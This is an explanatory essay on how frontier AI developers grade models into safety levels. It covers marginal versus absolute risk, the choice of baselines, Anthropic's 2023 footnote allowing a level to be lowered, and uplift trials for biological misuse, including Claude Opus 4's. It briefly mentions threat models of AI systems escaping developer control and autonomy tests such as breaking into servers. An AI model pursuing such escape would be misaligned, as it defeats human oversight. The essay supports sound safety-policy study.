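# Safety levels defined by risk relative to a baseline, and when an AI model's level can be lowered

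## Risk, baselines and safety levels

An AI safety level is a grade that determines which safeguards an AI model needs. Safeguards limit misuse or theft of a model. They include training it to refuse dangerous requests, screening requests and responses, checking who gets access, and protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model. These measures take time and money, and some hinder honest users, since a vaccine researcher asks many of the same questions as someone building a weapon. So developers grade their models and keep the strictest measures for the most dangerous ones.

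The companies set out the grades in policies that they wrote for themselves and published. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve developers had such a policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation METR. Most of the policies cover a few extreme dangers, chiefly biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control.

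### Thresholds and levels

Most of these policies work as if-then rules. The developer names in advance an ability that would make a model dangerous without extra protection, tests new models for it, and strengthens the safeguards once a model has it. This ability is called a capability threshold. One threshold in the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

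Crossing a threshold does not by itself keep a model off the market. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes six of the companies, describes a further judgement in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). After testing what the model could do without safeguards, the developer adds them and judges whether the risk from what people can still get out of the model is low enough for release.

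A graded scale combines several such rules, so that progressively higher levels of risk bring progressively more stringent measures (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, *Responsible Scaling*). In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) described three AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to define a fourth before training any model that reached ASL-3.

| Level | What the model can do | Security for the weights | Conditions on use |
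|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously nothing catastrophic: a language model from 2018, a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous ability, such as weapons information that a search engine would not turn up but that is too unreliable to use | Protection against opportunistic attackers | Refusal training, a usage policy, channels for reporting problems, tools that detect abuse |
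| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse over a baseline without language models, or shows low-level autonomy | Theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states | Strong misuse prevention, and a release only after experts have tried hard to extract dangerous help and failed |

Anthropic modelled the scale loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, and committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Keeping safeguards in step with models was still difficult in November 2026, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

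An ASL-3 finding concerned a model's underlying knowledge and abilities, regardless of its willingness to use them. Anthropic reasoned that a thief could almost certainly remove refusal training with a little further training, called fine-tuning, for less than 1 per cent of the model's original training cost. Better safeguards therefore cannot lower the level a model merits, because the level determines which safeguards are required. If the model's abilities also stay the same, only a change in the world around it can change its level.

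The meaning of "ASL" has shifted slightly. In 2023, "ASL-3" meant primarily a set of safety measures, though Anthropic also used it for any model whose abilities required them. In the October 2024 version of the policy, presented in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, ASL Standards are sets of safeguards only, and a model "operates under" one of them. Many versions have followed, and METR's *Published company policies* lists them up to version 3.4. Capability thresholds have remained through these revisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

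### Absolute and marginal risk

"Risk" in these policies can mean absolute risk or marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines absolute risk as the total amount of risk and marginal risk as a difference in risk relative to some baseline.

To make this exact, fix the event first. Anthropic's 2023 policy concerned catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Let R1 be the probability that such a catastrophe happens within a year when the model is available, and R0 the probability that it happens within a year in a world that is the same except that the model is missing. Then R1 is the absolute risk, from all causes, in the world with the model. There are two natural ways to compare it with R0:

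- the difference, R1 − R0, which is the marginal risk;
- the ratio, R1 / R0, which is the factor by which the model multiplies the danger that existed anyway.

The difference is the right measure for counting harm, because the ratio leaves out how large the danger was to begin with. Multiplying the difference by the number of people a catastrophe would kill gives the expected number of extra deaths a year, which someone could weigh against the model's benefits.

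The ratio and the difference can therefore disagree by a lot. In an invented example, one model raises the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic from 1 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000, and another raises the yearly chance of an equally deadly cyberattack from 2,000 in 100,000 to 2,200 in 100,000. The ratio is 10 for the epidemic and 1.1 for the cyberattack, so by that measure the epidemic model is far worse. But the differences are 9 and 200 in 100,000. If either catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, the epidemic model adds 0.9 expected deaths a year and the cyberattack model adds 20.

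On these numbers the difference looks like the better guide, but it is much harder to estimate. Suppose n groups attempt an attack each year and each succeeds with a small probability p. The yearly risk is then roughly n × p. If the model changes only the chance of success, from p0 to p1, the ratio is p1 / p0, which does not depend on n. The difference is n × (p1 − p0), so estimating it requires a value for n, and nobody has a good figure for the number of groups that will try to start an epidemic next year. Williams and colleagues make the same point. Catastrophes are rare and depend on context, and the evidence about them is thin, but a comparison can still be meaningful when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. Nuclear engineers, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, can often base their estimates on historical rates of component failure, while AI developers mostly have to rely on expert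 opinion.

The ratio also has weaknesses. It cancels n only if the model doesn't change n, and a model that makes an attack easier may lead people to try who otherwise wouldn't have. The ratio also stops being useful when R0 is close to zero. For a danger with no precedent, such as an AI system that evades its developer's control, the ratio is enormous or undefined even if the danger is small, while the difference is R1.

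The difference and the ratio can both change while the model stays the same, and one can change without the other. If a new defence halves every attacker's chance of success, with or without the model, R1 and R0 both halve, so the difference halves but the ratio stays the same. If R0 instead rises towards a constant R1, the difference and the ratio both fall even though nobody is safer.

The companies' wording does not always make clear which measure they mean. Anthropic's 2023 phrase, that access to the model "would substantially increase the risk" of deliberate catastrophe, could mean either. Google DeepMind's threshold for biological and similar weapons refers to additional expected harm at severe scale, which is a difference. Meta gives its critical grade only to a model without which a given threat scenario would not occur, so R0 for that scenario must be about zero. None of these definitions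 includes a number.

A small marginal risk also does not imply a small absolute risk. Under the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company should admit in its periodic risk reports when its models pose absolute risk but add little marginal risk.

### Why a level needs a counterfactual

A model's risk depends on whether it changes what an attacker can do, and judging that requires asking what the attacker would have done without it. This imagined alternative is the counterfactual, and a baseline is a description of it. Testing only whether a model contains dangerous knowledge may seem simpler, but textbooks also contain such knowledge and people can find it with search engines. That test would put a university library at ASL-3, along with almost any language model trained on a broad sample of published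 text.

Anthropic's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk included a comparison with a baseline, since it covered only devastation that an AI model directly caused and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". The description of ASL-2 made a similar comparison. A model could stay at ASL-2 if it gave out information related to catastrophic misuse, provided that this did not significantly raise the risk over existing sources such as search engines. It could also stay there if it gave information that an attacker could not easily find elsewhere, but too inconsistently to be of real use. Anthropic judged that Claude 2 did the first and sometimes the second. Even information that no search engine would find adds nothing to the risk if the attacker cannot tell it from the model's errors.

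The most direct way to measure the gap is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who have only the baseline tools. The 2023 policy mentioned such trials as a possible part of the checks before release. People with about as much expertise as real attackers would work in groups with and without the model, and Anthropic would measure the difference in their success, called uplift. Uplift helps estimate p in the formula above, usually for one part of an attack. Estimating R1 − R0 from it still requires assumptions about how many people will try, what else has to go right for them, and what obstacles they face.

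Comparisons of this kind are common outside AI. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In the notation used here, R1 must not exceed R0. A transport regulator can use a running system as the baseline, but for an AI model someone has to specify the world without it, which takes several decisions.

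### What a baseline has to settle

One choice in defining a baseline is its year. A developer can use a fixed baseline, which ties the comparison to a past date, or a moving baseline, which is updated as the world changes. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons refers to the tools available in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum found that Anthropic used 2023 for its initial assessments. Under a moving baseline, the same model can get different results when tested at different times.

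A baseline also depends on which tools people have without the model. Anthropic named search engines and textbooks in 2023, and Amazon names publicly available research and existing tools such as internet search. OpenAI adds that access to the baseline tools is unlimited. This matters because people with a paid journal subscription and a month to spend will do better without a model than people with a free search engine and an afternoon. A baseline could also let the comparison group consult a human expert.

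The result also depends on who the attackers are. A model may help a beginner a great deal without helping a specialist at all. OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology concerns novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft separately grades how much a model helps experts and people with moderate skill. For ASL-3, Anthropic expected the risk to appear first among non-state attackers. This group included hackers, terrorists and industrial spies but excluded roughly ten organisations with the resources or backing of a state. The choice of attacker affects both R1 and R0, so changing it can increase or decrease the difference between them.

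Defences also affect both the baseline and the risk compared with it. An attack that would succeed against unpatched software or an unvaccinated population may fail once the software is patched or the population vaccinated, so the developer has to decide whose defences to count, and as of what date. The Frontier Model Forum lists societal resilience among the factors companies weigh when judging whether a model is safe to release. The date for defences need not match the date for tools. OpenAI's 2021 clause covers only tools, so a developer could keep the 2021 date for tools while counting every later improvement in public health.

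The last choice is whether the baseline, the world without the model, includes other AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, names two options. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper reports that developers are inconsistent in specifying which they use. Some baselines fall between the two. Microsoft's includes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and a developer could also compare a new model with its own previous model. In 2023 Anthropic excluded other advanced AI systems from its baseline, in a footnote that also allowed a model's safety level to be lowered.

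## Anthropic's 2023 policy and the footnote that lets a level fall

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. In its fifth footnote, attached to the words "search engines" in the definition of ASL-2, Anthropic tied the levels to risk relative to a baseline. The company also named two developments that could move a model from ASL-3 down to ASL-2 and ruled out one kind of evidence for such a move. Anthropic thought the leading models of the time were probably all at ASL-2, so it was writing about a future model.

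### The wording, clause by clause

Anthropic opens the footnote by stating that ASLs are "defined by risk relative to baseline, excluding other advanced AI systems". This fits only one of the two ways a model could reach ASL-3, which was to substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe. The other was to show early signs of surviving and copying itself without human help. For that, the model had to pass at least half of a list of tasks, such as breaking into a deliberately weak server, and one success in ten tries counted as passing a task. This score involved no comparison with a baseline, so a better vaccine, for example, would not change it. Anthropic accordingly limited the downgrade to models that merited ASL-3 "for national security reasons", which in practice means misuse.

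Such a model "might later be reduced to ASL-2" if defences (for example, biological or cyber defences) advance, or if dangerous information becomes more widely available. The word "might" makes the downgrade optional, and Anthropic did not promise to look for opportunities to lower a model's level. Anthropic mentioned only reductions, but under the same definition a model at ASL-2 could later qualify as ASL-3 if defences decayed.

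The last sentence excludes the effects of other companies' language models from what counts as information becoming more available. Anthropic said it did this to avoid a race to the bottom, in which companies lower their safeguards because their competitors have. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly favours comparison with how people perform without AI.

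The two exclusions in the footnote don't quite match. "Other advanced AI systems" covers a program that designs proteins and, read literally, Anthropic's own earlier models, while "other companies' language models" covers neither. The footnote's last sentence also restricts only the information route. If a rival's model found and helped to fix thousands of software flaws, cyber defences would have advanced, and that sentence wouldn't stop Anthropic from counting the improvement. This seems right, since patched software is harder to attack regardless of who patched it.

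The footnote is harder to apply to information that has passed through a language model. Suppose someone uses a rival's chatbot to write a clear guide to a dangerous technique and posts it on a website, where any search engine can find it. The guide is now public, but it is also an effect of another company's language model, so under the footnote it should not count. To apply the rule, an evaluator would have to sort public information by its origin, which gets harder as people publish more text written by AI models.

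### Whether the baseline moves

Anthropic described the baseline in several places in the policy and used different words each time.

| Where it appears | Wording | Date | AI systems left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary table, under ASL-3 | "non-LLM baseline of risk" | None given | Large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots |
| Full definition of ASL-3 | "today's baseline level of risk", from sources such as search engines and textbooks | "Today" | None named |
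| Footnote 5 | "baseline, excluding other advanced AI systems" | None given | All other advanced AI |
| Appendix on tests for misuse | "the current baseline" | "Current" | None named |

"Today" could mean the day someone tests the model, in which case the baseline changes over time. If it means 19 September 2023, the baseline is fixed, and Anthropic would compare every later model with the search engines and textbooks of that year.

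Anthropic wrote in the footnote that wider availability of information could lower a level. This makes sense only if the baseline moves, at least for information. A baseline fixed in 2023 would not include a manual published in 2025, so the manual's publication could not narrow the gap between people with the model and people without it. The comparison is therefore with the present-day world, including its newest websites, vaccines and software patches, but without advanced AI.

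Nobody can observe the risk in that world, so it has to be estimated. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks an attack into steps and estimates how each step would go without language models, using the frequency of similar events, case studies, incident reports, and review by at least one specialist in the field. This works best for the recent past, because records from before 2023 reflect the defences and public information of those years. As those conditions change, the baseline depends more on judgement.

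### An example with numbers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that ten groups a year attempt a biological attack that would kill thousands of people. Each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success without the model and a 1 per cent chance with it. The expected number of successes is then 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year without the model and 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 a year with it, or about one a century compared with one a decade.

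The footnote allows for two kinds of change in the world. Better defences could cut every attacker's chance of success to a tenth of what it was. Or dangerous information could become public, raising the unaided chance from 0.1 to 0.8 per cent while the chance with the model stays at 1 per cent.

| | Successes a year without the model | Successes a year with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
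| At the start | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 10 |
| After better defences | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 10 |
| After publication of the information | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.25 |

The marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk without it, falls in both versions. After the defences improve, the risk with the model equals the initial risk without it, so a downgrade would reflect a safer world. After the publication, the risk with the model does not change, while the risk without it rises to eight times its initial level. The model adds less risk because attackers need it less, so a downgrade would not reflect a safer world. Total risk could even be higher than the table shows, since the new information might also help people who have the model.

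There is still an argument for the downgrade after publication. Suppose ASL-3 safeguards work perfectly and remove all the risk the model adds. At the start they prevent 0.09 successes a year. After the publication they prevent only 0.02, but they are just as expensive and cause honest users just as much trouble, so the effort might do more good elsewhere. However, the same safeguards would prevent even less after better defences, only 0.009 successes a year. A company that judged only by the difference the model makes would therefore have less reason to downgrade after the publication than after the improvement in defences.

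A company that judged by the ratio would do the opposite, because the ratio stays at 10 when defences improve and drops to 1.25 when the information gets out. It would lower the level only in the case where nobody is safer. Anthropic expected that better defences could lower a level, which helps to settle which measure it meant by "substantially increase the risk". Defences that work equally well against all attackers reduce the difference but not the ratio. A defence aimed at the step that the model makes easier would lower the ratio too.

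If Anthropic had fixed the baseline at the starting year's 0.01, the difference would be 0.010 − 0.01, or zero, after better defences, and it would still be 0.09 after the publication. The level would fall only when the world had become safer. But the difference would no longer measure what the model contributes. After the publication, the risk without any model is 0.08, so even a harmless model would seem to add 0.07 successes a year.

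The example also assumes ten attempts with or without the model, which could understate the risk the model adds. Anthropic wrote that a model could raise the risk by spreading capabilities to more people, lowering costs or enabling new methods of attack. If lower costs doubled the attempts to twenty, the expected number of successes with the model would be 0.20 at the start, 0.19 more than without it. Publishing the information could also attract more attackers, which would make the world more dangerous even if the model's contribution stayed the same.

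### What a downgrade would remove

The requirements are cumulative, so a model that drops from ASL-3 to ASL-2 loses whatever ASL-3 added. Anthropic's list of those additions is long:

- **Theft.** At ASL-3, staff reach the weights through managed interfaces and cannot simply download them, sensitive actions need more than one person, and a dedicated team attacks the company's own systems to find holes. ASL-2 has access limits and a programme against insider threats, but Anthropic designed it for opportunistic attackers.
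- **Testing before release.** World-class experts spend at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying to extract useful help, and they must fail. They have to repeat this for every form in which customers can use the model, including any service that lets customers train it further.
- **Monitoring.** Automated systems watch both customers and Anthropic's own staff for attempts at catastrophic misuse, and the inputs and outputs stay on file for at least 30 days.
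- **Response.** When someone reports a new way round the safeguards that could enable a catastrophe, Anthropic fixes it promptly, for instance within half the time in which the harm could realistically occur. It also exchanges reports of vulnerabilities and incidents with other developers.

After a downgrade, the model would still have refusal training, a usage policy and a classifier, which is a second AI model that flags harmful requests and responses. Anthropic already used a classifier at ASL-2, though it could switch it off for a few customers with extremely low-risk uses. Anthropic could also voluntarily keep any ASL-3 measure.

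Some of these measures are easier to restore than others. Anthropic can turn monitoring back on within days, but it cannot recover weights stolen while security was lower. The policy separates the risks of using a model from the risks of merely possessing it, so it would be natural to relax the filters first and the security much later, if at all. The footnote does not make this distinction, and moves the model from one complete set of measures to the other.

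### What the policy leaves out

Anthropic's policy set out a detailed procedure for deciding when a model needed a higher level. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months in case new techniques had made the model more capable. Effective compute measures the computing power used in training, adjusted to count better training methods. The tests were meant to give a warning while the model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute below the real threshold. If a model set off the warning before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would stop training while it worked out whether the danger was real.

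The policy has no equivalent for lowering a model's level, and Anthropic named no test that would show that defences had advanced. Its evaluations measure what a model can do, so they would give the same result before and after a country stockpiled a vaccine. To detect such a change, Anthropic would need evidence about hospitals, laboratories or software updates, much of which governments hold.

The policy also sets no minimum size for the change that would justify lowering a level. Defences improve a little every year and some dangerous information is always becoming public, so there are some grounds for a downgrade at almost any time. In the appendix on misuse, Anthropic promised to work out which abilities would raise the risk over the current baseline "past an unacceptable threshold". It said this required clear definitions of the baseline and of a significant increase, but it gave neither.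 It explained that there was fundamental uncertainty and disagreement about several matters, including "what our current risk is".

The policy also has no rule for raising a level again after it has been lowered. This matters most for the better-founded kind of downgrade, which relies on society's defences. A vaccine stockpile can expire and a government can cut the budget for disease surveillance, whereas published information stays published. The three-monthly tests would not detect lapsed defences, because the model would be no more capable than before. The nearest provision covers a model already on the market whose abilities Anthropic had underestimated. In that case the company would stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic could easily have added a similar rule for lapsed defences.

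It is also unclear who would decide to lower a level. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy document after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with the power to appoint some of the directors. A downgrade under footnote 5 might not require a change to the document, because the definition would stay the same and only the circumstances would differ. Anthropic did promise a formal process for modifying safety levels in response to new information, and it would have to share evaluation results with the board and the trust. The policy is stricter about relaxing restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could do so only in consultation with governments, and it would argue the case in public as far as possible.

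These gaps are easier to excuse in a first version, because Anthropic had no ASL-3 model to downgrade in 2023. But the footnote gave a company under commercial pressure a reason to relax its safeguards, and let the company decide when that reason applied.

### Relative and absolute thresholds

In March 2024, Anderson-Samways and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, objected to defining safety levels relative to a baseline, because the baseline can fluctuate and nobody knows it well. Estimates vary between studies, so an unscrupulous company could choose a high one and report that its model adds little risk by comparison.

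The think tank mainly criticised Anthropic's early guess at ASL-4, which a model would reach when AI had become the primary source of national security risk in a major area. It took this to mean that AI must add at least as much risk as exists without it. If biotechnology raised the non-AI risk of biological misuse to 10 per cent a year, the risk from AI would also have to reach 10 per cent before the level applied. And if better defences reduced the non-AI risk far enough, a model could reach ASL-4 without becoming more dangerous. Under footnote 5, better defences instead lower a model's level. The results differ because in the think tank's example defences reduce only the non-AI risk, while the footnote makes sense if they also reduce the risk from people who use the model.

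Anderson-Samways and colleagues recommended what they called absolute thresholds, meaning fixed numbers for the risk that AI adds, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would not otherwise have been possible. In this report's terms, that is still marginal risk, measured as a difference. They took their numbers from other industries, where regulators' upper limits for accidents that kill 1,000 or more people range from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 10 billion. They tentatively put ASL-4 in that range and ASL-3 a hundred times lower. They thought Anthropic's guess at ASL-4 was far too lenient. One estimate puts the non-AI risk of a bioweapons disaster on this scale above 1 in 100 a year, so under that guess a model could add about 1 in 100 a year before it reached ASL-4.

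Thresholds like these would make the footnote's downgrades rare. The model in the example adds 0.09 successes a year at the start, 0.009 after better defences and 0.02 after the publication. All three figures exceed 1 in 10,000, so the model would be at ASL-4 or higher throughout. To get below even the most lenient ASL-3 threshold, 1 in a million, the initial figure would have to shrink by a factor of 90,000. A fixed threshold therefore specifies how large the change must be, which Anthropic left out. But it doesn't solve the problem with public information. If the published material were so good that unaided attackers also succeeded 1 per cent of the time, the difference would be zero and the model would fall below any threshold of this kind, even though 0.10 successes a year would still be expected.

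Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also prefer the difference to the ratio when AI worsens an existing danger. They point out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they doubt that anyone can yet estimate AI risks well enough to base decisions on the estimates. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about the attackers and about society's weak points. A hard limit on estimated risk also gives companies a motive to produce low estimates. For now, they would use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and would base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

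This is a serious reply to the think tank, because the difference depends on the number of groups. If that number could be anywhere from three to thirty in the example, the model's initial contribution could be anywhere from 0.027 to 0.27 successes a year. SaferAI, a non-profit that reviewed OpenAI's safety framework, is more optimistic. It argues that an estimate with a tenfold range is still useful, and that AI companies would improve with each attempt, as the nuclear industry did. That may be right, but a tenfold range is too wide for some of the changes that matter here, such as the publication in the example, which reduces the model's contribution by a factor of only 4.5.

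The question was still open in 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with industries that judge risk against a stable baseline and a stated limit. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The paper warns that shifting baselines may let absolute risk rise across the AI industry without anyone noticing. The information route in footnote 5 could contribute to that rise even if rival models were excluded from the baseline. A series of small disclosures could raise the unaided risk from 0.01 to nearly 0.10, and the same model would look safer after each one.

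A decision to downgrade may need less information than a decision about the original level, because it compares the same model at two dates. If the number of attempts has stayed about the same, the evaluator only has to estimate how much the chance of success has changed. In the example, better defences cut the chance of success with the model to a tenth, while the publication doesn't change it. Anthropic could therefore have required evidence that people who have the model are now less likely to succeed, as well as evidence that the model adds less. That condition would allow a downgrade after better defences but not after the publication, and the evaluator wouldn't need to know whether there are three groups or thirty.

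## Claude Opus 4 and baselines fixed at 2021 or 2023

By May 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had each set a threshold for biological weapons relative to a baseline from a past year. Information that becomes public after that year can therefore no longer lower a model's level, although Anthropic had allowed for this in its 2023 footnote. Fixing the year also made uplift trials harder to run, because researchers can't reproduce the conditions of 2023 for a control group.

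### The years in the policies

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. For its threshold on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". It assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year, but started without specialised expertise. In a footnote, it admitted that this comparison is hard to make in practice. It said it chose 2023 to see how much risk the current generations of models are creating.

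A moving baseline could hide that risk. Suppose a company compares each new model only with its predecessor, and each one makes attackers 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the last. No single comparison looks alarming, but after four models attackers are about five times as likely to succeed as they were at the start (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), and only a comparison with the starting year shows the full increase.

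OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also contains dated baselines, and the two companies use them for AI research as well as for weapons.

| Policy | Ability in question | What the company compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Helping novices create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Speeding up OpenAI's own research | Its researchers' 2024 baseline |
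| Anthropic, May 2025 | Helping people with basic training obtain or use weapons | Online resources of 2023 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Dramatically speeding up AI progress | The average rate of progress from early 2018 to early 2024 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replacing scarce experts in the design of novel weapons | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

OpenAI also uses 2021 as a baseline when it decides which dangers to track. A harm has to be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost without frontier AI, using the tools available in, for example, 2021.

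The gap between 2021 and 2023 matters because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the online resources of 2023, read literally, include chatbots. Anthropic evidently did not mean to include them, since it gave the control group in its own trial only basic internet resources. It later did include them in the baseline for novel weapons. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses that threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so any help those models gave is part of the baseline. The same version has no year in its threshold for known weapons, which is the one that mattered for Claude Opus 4.

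### An uplift trial that left the question open

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. In the system card, which describes the model and its safety tests, Anthropic reported an uplift trial in which groups of 8 to 10 outside participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had "basic internet resources", and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Of the seven companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported such a trial.

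The control group scored 25 per cent on average, give or take 13 points. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 42 per cent, give or take 11. People with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, give or take 13. Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing each group's score by the control group's, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

Anthropic's threat analysis put the limit of acceptable risk at an uplift ratio of 2.8 and the start of significant additional risk at 5. In the trial, Opus 4 was below both, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. From these results alone, one might have expected Anthropic to clear the model.

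But the groups were small, and if each score moves to the edge of its margin, the ratio for Opus 4 could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3. The ratio would have reached 2.8 if the control group had scored 22.5 per cent instead of 25. The trial could clear Opus 4 or leave the question open, but it could not have shown that the model had reached the upper line. Anthropic does not discuss this limitation. When the control group scores 25 per cent, even a group with perfect plans reaches a ratio of only 4. Anthropic had an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means the difference between the two scores, the most any model could have achieved was 0.75.

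The other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 carried out two long virology tasks by itself, scoring 83 per cent on one and 72 per cent on the other. Anthropic treated scores below 50 per cent as reassuring and scores above 80 per cent as a sign of ASL-3. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

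Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could make a positive case that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had foreseen that there might be a substantial period in which it could neither show that its models were close to a threshold nor rule it out. Opus 4 was in this position. Anthropic announced that it had not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections, and that it might "remove or adjust" them if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

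Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questions whether Anthropic's tests supported the decision. The tests would not support a claim that Opus 4 can help a novice build a weapon. But Anthropic's chief scientist said only that the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists, according to Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. That possibility seems a sufficient reason for a precaution, especially as the safeguards were ready. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing them for later models, although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

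The decision also made possible a kind of downgrade that the 2023 footnote did not cover. Anthropic could lower the model's level after learning more about what the model could do, even if defences and public information stayed the same.

### From written plans to laboratory work

Anthropic called text-based trials much weaker than real-world scenarios, where carrying out a plan also takes hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. In February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published evidence on hands-on skill in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

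They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet. The other, of 77, could also use the leading models of Anthropic (including Opus 4), Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that model the production of a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

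The main outcome was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. People who had them were somewhat more successful at four of the five tasks, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could range from a small hindrance to more than doubling the chance of success, but they put the probability of at least some benefit at about 85 per cent.

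The trial was too small to answer its main question because the work proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the control group's actual success rate, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference. The interval is more informative because it suggests that the uplift on a typical task was probably below 2.6.

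Anthropic's limit of 2.8 applied to an attacker's total uplift, while the 2.62 is for one task, so the lower figure doesn't show that Opus 4 never needed ASL-3. An attack needs many steps, and modest gains can multiply. Three independent tasks with an uplift of 1.42 each would give 2.9 overall. Hong and colleagues' estimate for the core sequence is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the gains may not multiply in practice. The participants were also more restricted than the attackers in Anthropic's policy. They had 39 four-hour sessions, where Anthropic assumed up to a year, and they could not study between sessions or ask anyone for help. However, they didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory. The trial is evidence that Opus 4 gave novices only modest help with laboratory work, but it doesn't amount to the positive case that Anthropic required of itself.

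The result supports even fewer conclusions about 2026 models. Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate, and their data suggest why it could go out of date. Participants struggled where the models got specifics wrong. Their belief that the models were helping fell between the second week and the eighth, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Four in ten participants with AI access never uploaded an image to it. Users would face fewer of these obstacles if they had more practice or a newer model that made fewer mistakes. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models.

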